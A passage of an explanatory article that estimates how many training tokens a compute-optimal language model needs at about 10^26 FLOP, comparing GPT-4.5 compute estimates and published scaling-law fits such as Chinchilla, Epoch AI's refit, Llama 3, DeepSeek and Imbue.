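# How many tokens compute-optimal training needs near 10^26 FLOP, and whether enough text existed

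## What is being compared, and how large were the training runs?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. In a stage called pretraining, its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, batch by batch, adjusting the numbers inside the model after each batch so that its predictions improve slightly. Pretraining requires both computing power and text. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks what goes into AI systems, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The world's stock of writing grows far more slowly, so a developer with enough chips should eventually run out of new text.

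The question is whether that point had arrived by 2024 and 2025 for training runs of about 10^26 arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

People asked whether enough text existed because growth in training compute seemed to stall after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and one explanation was that developers had run short of text. Most of the best models of the next two and a half years used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier full generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

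Limited chip supply is another possible explanation. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs (the chips that do the training) at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, while the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. From late 2024, developers also put more effort into training models, after pretraining, to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. Epoch AI mentions the supply of good text only as a possible limit on later growth.

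The stall shows up among the best models but much less among the largest. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, used about 22 times GPT-4's compute on Epoch AI's figures, almost exactly what fivefold growth a year would give over the 23 months between them. For other developers, slow growth fits a text shortage, a chip shortage and a better use for the money about equally well, so the growth curve can't separate these explanations. Comparing how much text a run of this size would have needed with how much existed might help.

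### Tokens, parameters and loss

A model processes text as tokens, each about four bytes or 0.8 of an English word, so a trillion tokens is about 800 billion words. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model.

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over many positions, so a lower loss means better predictions. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 1.39 at that position, and a probability of 1/2 gives 0.69. Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

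"How much data" can mean either unique tokens or training tokens, and confusing the two would make the comparison wrong. Unique tokens (U) are the tokens in the dataset, each counted once. Training tokens (D) are all the tokens the model processes during the run, including repeats. One full pass over the dataset is called an epoch, so three epochs over 5 trillion unique tokens make 15 trillion training tokens. GPT-4 may have been trained on repeated text. Epoch AI's spreadsheet *Compute-intensive models* cites second-hand reports that OpenAI trained it on 13 trillion tokens in two passes, which would mean about 6.5 trillion unique tokens. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

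U is the number of unique tokens available, and D is the number of tokens a training run needs. A developer with too little unique text can make up some of the difference by repeating it, though repeated tokens help less than new ones.

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. If the model is too large, training ends before it has learned all it could, and if it is too small, it has so little capacity that more text barely lowers its loss. The split between model size and text that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. Researchers usually state it as a ratio of tokens to parameters, r = D/N, and the best-known rule of thumb is r = 20.

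### Six operations per parameter per token

The size of a run, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. N and D almost entirely determine C.

Nearly all of a language model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of parameters. For each token in a forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, so it performs two operations per parameter.

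Then comes the backward pass, in which the training software works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It starts from the output and goes back a layer at a time, carrying an error signal. Each layer needs two calculations. One combines the error signal with the numbers that originally came into the layer, and gives the adjustment for that layer's parameters. The other pushes the error signal back through the parameters, so that the layer below has something to work with. Each of these is a multiplication of the same size as the forward one and costs another two operations per parameter. Two forward and four backward make six, for every token in the run:

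C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so the run took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total Meta reported.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the step in which the model compares the tokens of a passage with one another. That step takes more computation as passages get longer, but it adds little for models this big and passages of ordinary length. In a sparse model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts, N counts only the active parameters, meaning those a given token uses. D includes repeated tokens, because processing a token takes as much computation the fifth time as the first.

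For a given compute budget C, doubling the number of training tokens D means halving the number of parameters N. If a developer keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed as budgets grow, N and D each grow with the square root of C, so ten times the compute requires only about 3.2 times the text.

### GPT-4.5, judged by its scores

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, parameter count or token count. Outsiders have to estimate the compute from the model's test results or from what they can learn about OpenAI's chips, and the two methods give rather different numbers.

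Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the estimate "low-precision". When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch estimates compute from the model's scores on standard benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score. Its final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Because newer models get better results from the same compute, Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

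Epoch AI tested the method by estimating the training compute of some models for which it already knew the figure. Its estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, fairly close to the actual 3.8 × 10^25. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was 4.6 times too high. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For GPT-4.5, an error of 2.2 times in either direction would put its compute between 2.9 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

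The real uncertainty is probably larger. No model in the check was bigger than Llama 3.1 405B, so GPT-4.5 lies beyond anything on which Epoch AI tried the method. There is also a problem peculiar to the question about text. Working back from scores assumes that a model got a normal amount of performance out of its compute, and GPT-4.5 may not have. Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from its rival Anthropic. Suppose a shortage of text really had made the run inefficient. The scores would then be low for the compute, the estimate would come out too small, and a too-small estimate would make the text look sufficient. (Better training methods push the other way. Epoch AI declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro like this because a later model would look bigger than it was.)

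### GPT-4.5, judged by its chips

In a study of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2024, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the GPT-4.5 run from the size of the cluster and the length of the run, because it judged that it had better evidence about these than about the FLOP. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's main data-centre chip at the time, ran for 90 to 165 days. It based the chip count on Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, partly using satellite images. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of Epoch AI's estimate.

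The study stopped at dollars, but turning chips and days into FLOP takes one multiplication. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second in the usual 16-bit number format, call it 10^15. No training run gets near that, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Nvidia reported 41 to 42% of the maximum for its own Nemotron-4 340B, according to *Compute-intensive models*. At 40%, an H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

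- 40,000 chips for 90 days: 40,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP
- 100,000 chips for 165 days: 100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 165 × 86,400 ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP

Even the low corner is almost twice the figure from the benchmarks.

The two corners overstate the spread because each combines extreme values of both inputs. If cluster size and duration vary independently, there is only a 1% chance that both fall below their 10th percentiles. If each is also symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 10th-to-90th percentile range for their product shrinks to about 1.5 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26, with a median near 2.7 × 10^26. The range would be even narrower if OpenAI planned a fixed amount of training, because more chips would have meant fewer days.

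These estimates assume 40% utilisation, which may be too high. According to leaked figures cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor, for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about a third of the maximum those chips could have delivered in that time. At the same utilisation, the low and high estimates for GPT-4.5 fall to about 1.0 × 10^26 and 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

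The GPT-4.5 run also did not fit on a single cluster. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in a company discussion of the project that the compute "was not available as part of one cluster" (quoted in the web notes *GPT 4.5*). This makes any estimate based on one site less certain, because chips elsewhere would add to the total, while slower links between sites would tend to lower utilisation. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. GPT-4.5 therefore cannot have used more chips than the top of Epoch AI's range.

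The number format could matter more than any of this. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If OpenAI did most of the training in 8 bits at the same utilisation, the same chips and days give 2.5 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, assumes 8-bit training for every large model from 2024 on. Three months at 40% utilisation then gives 2 × 10^26 FLOP for 2024 models, on 32,000 H100s, and 6 × 10^26 for 2025 models, on 100,000. Nesov thinks GPT-4.5 was probably at the 2025 scale. In 16 bits, the 2025 calculation gives about 3 × 10^26, close to the middle of the range from Epoch AI's inputs, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from the format. An 8-bit operation still counts as a whole operation in 6ND, so a developer who gets twice as many out of the same chips can train a bigger model and will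 want more text to train it on.

Training cost gives a rough check on the chip count. In its piece on GPT-5, Epoch AI used about $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pretraining, and in a note it guessed that the true cost was slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on Grok 4. At $2 per H100-hour, the going rate in Epoch AI's cost study, $200 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision, and $500 million buys about 3.6 × 10^26. These figures agree with the chip count, but the two estimates are hardly independent because Epoch AI produced both.

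Evidence from the chips deserves more weight than evidence from the scores, because it bears directly on how much arithmetic OpenAI could do and doesn't depend on whether the model turned out well. If OpenAI trained in 16 bits, GPT-4.5 seems most likely to have used between 1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 6.4 × 10^25 looks low. The 6.4 × 10^25 figure is still worth keeping because it is the only one for the model on Epoch AI's list and the case most favourable to the view that there was enough text.

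### The other large runs

Epoch AI's list allows a comparison with GPT-4.5's neighbours. The labels are the institute's own.

| Model | Developer and release | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Chips and duration |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
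| Grok 3 | xAI, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | Chips, duration and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Comparison with related models |

Only the Llama figure comes from numbers that the developer published in full. *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% interval for GPT-4 of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4 may have been a larger run than Llama 3.1 405B. The Claude Opus 4 figure is close to a guess. Epoch AI estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, reasons that Opus 4 is a larger and later model, and gives it a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

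The compute estimate for Grok 3 is better supported. xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said that Grok 3 took about 15 times the compute of Grok 2, which had taken more than GPT-4. At 40% utilisation in 16 bits, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP would take the whole cluster about 133 days, which is plausible. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok 3 as the first model in Epoch's data above 10^26 FLOP. If the chip-based estimates are right, GPT-4.5 passed that threshold in the same month.

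The largest known training run by late 2026 was GPT-6 Astra's. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, puts its whole training at almost 10^27 FLOP, a number that Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) traces to Epoch AI's estimates. That is about twice the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI gives for Grok 4. How much of GPT-6 Astra's compute went into pretraining, the part that uses up text, is not public.

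### Four budgets

Four budgets cover the runs of 2024 and 2025. The smallest, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5. The second, 10^26, is about the lowest figure for GPT-4.5 that is consistent with the evidence on chips. The third, 2 × 10^26, is in the lower half of the chip-based range for GPT-4.5. It also matches Nesov's figure for the models of 2024 and is the most that Epoch AI thinks likely for Claude Opus 4. The largest, 4.6 × 10^26, is the figure for Grok 3 and also happens to be the upper end of the 16-bit range for GPT-4.5.

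The largest budget is about seven times the smallest but requires only about 2.7 times as many tokens, because the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. A wrong guess about that ratio could easily change the token estimate by more.

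## How many tokens do the published scaling laws ask for?

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The researchers trained more than 400 language models to find the best way to divide compute between model size and training text. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. Researchers use runs like these to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the results of much larger runs. Nobody can afford to train models of ten different sizes at 10^26 FLOP each, so every estimate of the optimum at that scale is an extrapolation from runs thousands of times smaller.

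Until then, developers had followed a scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Under that law, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers therefore trained many of the large models of the time on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style tests in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

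The test showed that Gopher, at about one token per parameter, was trained on far too few tokens. It could not show that 20 tokens per parameter is better than 15 or 40. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated that the best model size for Gopher's compute was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they chose 70 billion partly because of the dataset they had. With the same compute, a 40-billion-parameter model would have been trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter.

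### The rule of thumb at four budgets

Putting N = D/r into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/r, so

D = √(rC/6)

With r = 20 and C = 10^26, the formula gives √(3.33 × 10^26) = 1.83 × 10^13 tokens. A compute-optimal run would therefore train a model with 0.91 trillion parameters on 18.3 trillion tokens, or about 15 trillion words. The same formula gives 14.6 trillion tokens at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 25.8 trillion at 2 × 10^26 and 39 trillion at 4.6 × 10^26.

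The number of tokens needed grows with the square root of r as well as of C. Doubling r raises it by only 41%, and r would have to fall from 20 to 5 to halve it. Only a large disagreement about r would change the answer much, but the published fits do disagree that much.

### Three methods, two answers

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimum in three ways.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) first estimates the optimal number of tokens from training curves. The researchers trained each model size for four different lengths of time and recorded how the loss fell as compute increased. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the model with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to those models. By this method, the optimal number of tokens grows as C^0.50, where C is training compute. The paper's table gives 21.2 trillion tokens at 1.27 ×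 10^26 FLOP, which scales down to 18.8 trillion at 10^26.

Approach 2 in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the isoFLOP method, holds compute fixed and varies model size. The experiments used nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and at each budget the smaller models were trained on more text. A parabola fitted to the losses at each budget gives the model size with the lowest loss. The optimal number of tokens grows as C^0.51, where C is compute. The paper's table lists 26.5 trillion tokens at 1.59 × 10^26 FLOP, which scales down to 20.9 trillion at 10^26.

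Their last method, Approach 3, fits one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited training text. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

The optimum follows from a trade-off. With compute fixed, a developer who adds 1% more tokens has to remove 1% of the parameters. That lowers the text penalty by about β% of itself and raises the size penalty by about α% of itself. At the optimum the two changes cancel:

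αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Putting N = C/(6D) into this and solving for D gives

D = (βB/αA)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

The optimal number of tokens therefore grows as C^b, where b = α/(α+β). If α and β are equal, b is one half and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as compute grows. If α is larger than β, the ratio rises with compute.

This method gave a much higher estimate than the other two. The paper's table lists 43.5 trillion tokens at 1.36 × 10^26 FLOP, which scales to about 37 trillion at 10^26. The coefficients printed in the text (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) instead give about 50 trillion tokens, or 150 tokens per parameter. The paper's estimates for a 10^26 FLOP run therefore range from 19 to 50 trillion tokens.

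### Epoch AI's refit

Most of that disagreement came from a mistake. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by Epoch AI, rebuilt 240 of the original paper's data points from one of its charts, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. It then refitted the same formula.

Rounding caused part of the trouble. The paper rounds β to 0.28, but comments in its source file show the unrounded value, 0.2849. Using the unrounded exponents lowers the optimum at 10^26 FLOP from 50 trillion tokens to 39 trillion.

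The rest came from a fault in the fitting. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best values. This fault also explains the original paper's oddly narrow margins of error, which according to Besiroglu and colleagues would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

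Their corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

At C = 10^26, the optimum works out as follows:

- βB/αA = (0.3658 × 2085.43)/(0.3478 × 482.01) = 762.9/167.6 = 4.55
- 1/(α+β) = 1/0.7136 = 1.401, and 4.55^1.401 = 8.36
- α/(α+β) = 0.4874, and (10^26/6)^0.4874 = 1.96 × 10^12
- D = 8.36 × 1.96 × 10^12 = 1.64 × 10^13

At 10^26 FLOP, this gives 16.4 trillion tokens for a model with 1.02 trillion parameters, or 16 tokens per parameter. As a check, the size penalty is 0.032 and the text penalty is 0.031, and multiplying each by its exponent gives equal values, as it should at the optimum.

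Besiroglu and colleagues point out that nostalgebraist's *chinchilla's wild implications*, a popular essay on running out of text, used the faulty values, as did some of Epoch AI's own earlier work. At 10^26 FLOP, those values overstate the text needed by a factor of two to three.

Besiroglu and colleagues find their refit consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP and above, which means 8 to 26 trillion tokens at 10^26 FLOP. They left out five runs with unusually high losses, and including them changes their best estimate to 25.6 tokens per parameter. Still, the refit agrees with the training-curve and isoFLOP methods, and the original Approach 3 agrees with neither, so the 37 and 50 trillion figures can be set aside.

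### Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the isoFLOP experiments Meta ran before training Llama 3.1 405B, which used budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. Extrapolating the results to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP gives an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Meta's final model was very close to this. Extrapolated further, to 10^26 FLOP, the same law gives about 28 trillion tokens.

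The formula printed in the report does not reproduce the report's own figure of 16.55 trillion tokens, again because of rounding. The formula is D = 0.29 × C^0.53, which gives only 10.5 trillion tokens at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Meta's exponent as 0.537 and recovers 0.5368 from the data points in Meta's chart. An exponent of 0.537 gives 15.8 trillion, and rounding in the last digits can account for the remaining gap. Adding 0.007 to the exponent raises the answer by about half because C has 26 digits. It is therefore safer to scale up from 16.55 trillion than to use the printed formula.

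The 16.55 trillion figure may itself be inaccurate. Czech and colleagues fitted Meta's data with both the isoFLOP method and the full loss formula, and the isoFLOP answer at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP was about 60% higher. The isoFLOP method fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, but the true curve is lopsided when α and β differ, so the parabola's minimum is slightly off. Most of the error in Meta's data, however, came from budgets where the model sizes tried were not centred on the optimum or where the curve was too shallow to locate its minimum. With those points removed, the two methods nearly agreed.

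If Meta's estimate was too high by that much, the optimum for Llama 3.1 405B was nearer 10 trillion tokens. The loss formula fitted to the same data has almost equal exponents, so the optimal ratio would stay near 17 tokens per parameter, and training at 10^26 FLOP would need about 17 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data gives a similar figure, though that data came from a different company's models, text and tokens. This agreement is probably the best reason to think the true figure is nearer 17 trillion than 28 trillion.

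### DeepSeek and Imbue

The lowest and highest of the later estimates both rest on thinner evidence.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fitted a scaling law for its first language model, DeepSeek LLM. The survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that DeepSeek used eight compute budgets from 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and found D = 5.8316 × C^0.4757, where D is the optimal number of training tokens and C is compute in FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives 13.6 trillion tokens, or about 11 per parameter. DeepSeek measured model size in operations per token, which is about six times the number of parameters. 10^26 FLOP is more than 300,000 times the largest budget DeepSeek used.

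The highest estimate comes from Imbue, a company that trained its own 70-billion-parameter model. *Open-sourcing CARBS* describes the software Imbue used to tune that model's settings over hundreds of small runs. The best ratio in those runs averaged about 20 tokens per parameter but rose with scale. Imbue published a chart of this trend without a formula. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* reads the chart as a rise from 12 to 28 tokens per parameter over a hundredfold increase in compute, ending at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At that rate, the number of tokens grows as C^0.59, where C is compute. Extrapolating the trend to 10^26 FLOP gives about 180 tokens per parameter and 55 trillion tokens.

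Imbue calls the trend "a weak signal". It judged models by their performance after further training on test-like questions, while the other studies used pretraining loss. It also added machines as the models grew, which changed how much text each model processed between updates, and its study included fewer large models than DeepMind's. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* still draws on the chart to conclude that the optimum at high compute could be anywhere from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The upper half of that range depends almost entirely on a trend line through Imbue's small runs.

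### Why the fits spread out

The table compares the fits at 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the largest compute budget in DeepMind's isoFLOP runs, and at 10^26 FLOP. All figures are for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

| Fit | Tokens grow as | At 3 × 10^21 FLOP (billion tokens) | At 10^26 FLOP (trillion tokens) | Tokens per parameter at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | C^0.476 | 96 | 13.6 | 11 |
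| Epoch AI's refit (Besiroglu and colleagues) | C^0.487 | 102 | 16.4 | 16 |
| Rule of thumb, r = 20 | C^0.50 | 100 | 18.3 | 20 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | C^0.50 | 101 | 18.8 | 21 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, isoFLOP | C^0.51 | 103 | 20.9 | 26 |
| Llama 3, as Meta reported it | C^0.537 | 104 | 28 | 46 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, loss formula, from their table | C^0.54 | 131 | 37 | 81 |
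| Hoffmann and colleagues, loss formula, printed coefficients | C^0.55 | 167 | 50 | 153 |
| Imbue, read from its chart | C^0.59 | 118 | 55 | 182 |

Apart from the two rows with the fitting error, the estimates at 3 × 10^21 FLOP all lie between 96 and 118 billion tokens. They agree to within about 20%, even though they come from researchers at five organisations who used different text and code. At 10^26 FLOP, the same fits differ by a factor of four.

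Small differences in the exponent explain most of the variation in the token estimates. Compute grows about 33,000-fold from 3 × 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, so each extra 0.01 in the exponent adds 11% to the tokens, and an extra 0.05 adds 68%. The standard error on Epoch AI's exponent is about 0.02.

Even a well-fitted exponent may not hold near 10^26 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their results curved slightly, so that fits to the smallest runs and fits to the largest gave different lines. They did not include this curvature in their estimates, but thought it might mean that the best models for large budgets are even smaller than they estimated, and so need more text.

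Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for alternative fits to four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla and Llama 3 data. They found pairs of formulas that matched the runs at least as well as the standard procedure's fit. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the formulas in a pair differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The paper tested loss forecasts at a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, so its result doesn't convert into a range for tokens. But 10^26 FLOP is 10,000 times the compute of Meta's largest experiment, and it would be surprising if the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters were much more certain than the loss.

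### Tuning, counting and the kind of text

The exponents depend on how carefully researchers run the small experiments. The clearest case is the gap between Kaplan's scaling law and Chinchilla's. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed the causes of the gap one at a time, over more than 900 training runs.

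When Porian and colleagues first reproduced Kaplan's result on web text, the optimal number of tokens grew only as C^0.17. Kaplan had left the model's last layer, which computes a probability for each possible token, out of the compute count. That layer is about 10% of the computation in a large model but can be nearly all of it in a very small one. Counting it raised the exponent to 0.29. Kaplan had also used a long warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the adjustments to the model start small and grow, and the smallest models reached their optimum before it ended. A shorter warmup raised the exponent to 0.40. Matching the later decrease in the size of the adjustments to the length of each run raised it to 0.43. Finally, they tuned the training settings separately for each model size and got 0.50, with an optimum of 14 to 16 tokens per parameter.

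These seemingly minor decisions have large effects. A developer who started from 100 billion tokens at 3 × 10^21 FLOP and followed Kaplan's published exponent of 0.27 would have calculated that a 10^26 FLOP run needed less than 2 trillion tokens, and nobody would have worried about running out of text. Of the known mistakes, Kaplan's made the need look too small, while the faulty Chinchilla fit made it look too large.

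The optimal number of tokens per parameter also depends on the text. Besiroglu and colleagues report that DeepSeek found better data lowers it, which may partly explain why DeepSeek's estimate is the lowest. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes experiments that used several methods to select the best documents from two large collections of filtered web text. The optimum was about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for both collections and every selection method, which would mean 13 to 14 trillion tokens at 10^26 FLOP.

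Code may need more tokens per parameter than general text. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), a model trained on code with 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP did significantly better at 150 tokens per parameter than at 20. At that higher ratio, a 10^26 FLOP run on code alone would need 50 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found a much lower ratio when they repeated their isoFLOP analysis on code from GitHub. For Gopher's compute budget, they estimated an optimum of 1.6 trillion tokens and 59 billion parameters, or 27 tokens per parameter. Code made up only 17% of Llama 3's training mix, so even the higher ratio would apply to a small part of a general model's text.

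The number of tokens needed also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the optimal number of bytes per parameter stays nearly constant, whatever the size of the tokens. Meta's switch from Llama 2's tokenizer to Llama 3's raised the average token from 3.17 to 3.94 characters of English. If bytes per parameter should stay fixed, a run with Llama 3's tokenizer needs about 10% fewer tokens but about 11% more text than a run with Llama 2's on the same compute. Both differences are small next to the other uncertainties.

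### Does the ratio rise with compute?

If the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises steadily with compute, 20 is too low for a 10^26 FLOP run and 18.3 trillion tokens is an underestimate. Research from 2025 and 2026 is split on whether the ratio does rise this way.

*Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to find that the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute. The team, mostly from the Chinese company StepFun, trained about 1,000 models using some 3 million H100-hours. They fitted a more flexible formula, in which the value of extra text depends on the size of the model. The formula predicted the loss of a model several times larger than any used in the fitting to within 0.5%. It gives 20 tokens per parameter as optimal only at around 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP, with a higher ratio at larger budgets. The team cites the high ratios of recent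 models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 as support. This is weak evidence, since developers often train a model on more text than is compute-optimal to make it cheaper to run.

A year later a team at Meta reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, took 404 of StepFun's results and added one exponent, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

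With k below 1, parameters and text reinforce each other, which the original formula does not allow. In most tests on StepFun's data, this version predicted unseen runs better than both the Chinchilla formula and StepFun's own. Under this version, the best ratio *falls* with compute, as C^-0.11. Videau and colleagues also estimated the trend directly from the slopes of the measured losses, without fitting a formula to the whole loss surface, and got a slightly steeper fall.

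But on 134 of Meta's own runs, the same formula gives a ratio of tokens to parameters that rises roughly as C^0.07. From 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, that would more than double the ratio, while the fall in StepFun's data would divide it by about 3.5. Compared with a constant ratio, Meta's trend would raise the number of tokens needed at 10^26 FLOP by half, and StepFun's would cut it by nearly half. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the data and the architecture. They give their coefficients to only two figures, which is too few to extrapolate to 10^26 FLOP with any confidence.

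Other recent work finds no trend in the ratio of tokens to parameters. For the models trained on filtered web text, the ratio was 10 to 12 and did not change significantly with compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis and found that its guidance still applied. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both exponents in the loss formula are one third, which would make the ratio constant at (B/A)³. Even then, the constant would be hard to measure, because a 10% error in B/A changes the ratio by about a third.

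A constant ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is a reasonable middle estimate because the evidence that the ratio rises is about as good as the evidence that it falls, though no one has shown that it is constant. DeepSeek's law and Meta's original one are sensible outer estimates. Imbue's law is well above both, but it is a single trend that Imbue itself hardly trusts.

| Training compute (FLOP) | DeepSeek LLM | Epoch AI's refit | r = 20 | Llama 3, as reported |
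|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 × 10^25 | 11 | 13 | 14.6 | 22 |
| 10^26 | 14 | 16 | 18.3 | 28 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 19 | 23 | 25.8 | 40 |
| 4.6 × 10^26 | 28 | 35 | 39 | 63 |

The entries are in trillions of training tokens and assume a dense model that reads each piece of text once. Uncertainty about the ratio matters about as much as uncertainty about GPT-4.5's compute. Under Meta's reported law, a run at the smallest budget needs nearly as much text as a run with three times the compute needs under Epoch AI's refit.

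## How do sparse models, overtraining and undertraining change the figure?

The estimate of about 18 trillion tokens for a 10^26 FLOP run assumes a dense model, plenty of text, and a developer who wants the lowest possible loss. A sparse model does best with more tokens, and a developer who expects many users has a reason to use even more. A developer with less text can train anyway but will get a worse model for the same money, and scaling laws give a rough estimate of how much worse.

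### Why sparse models do best with more text

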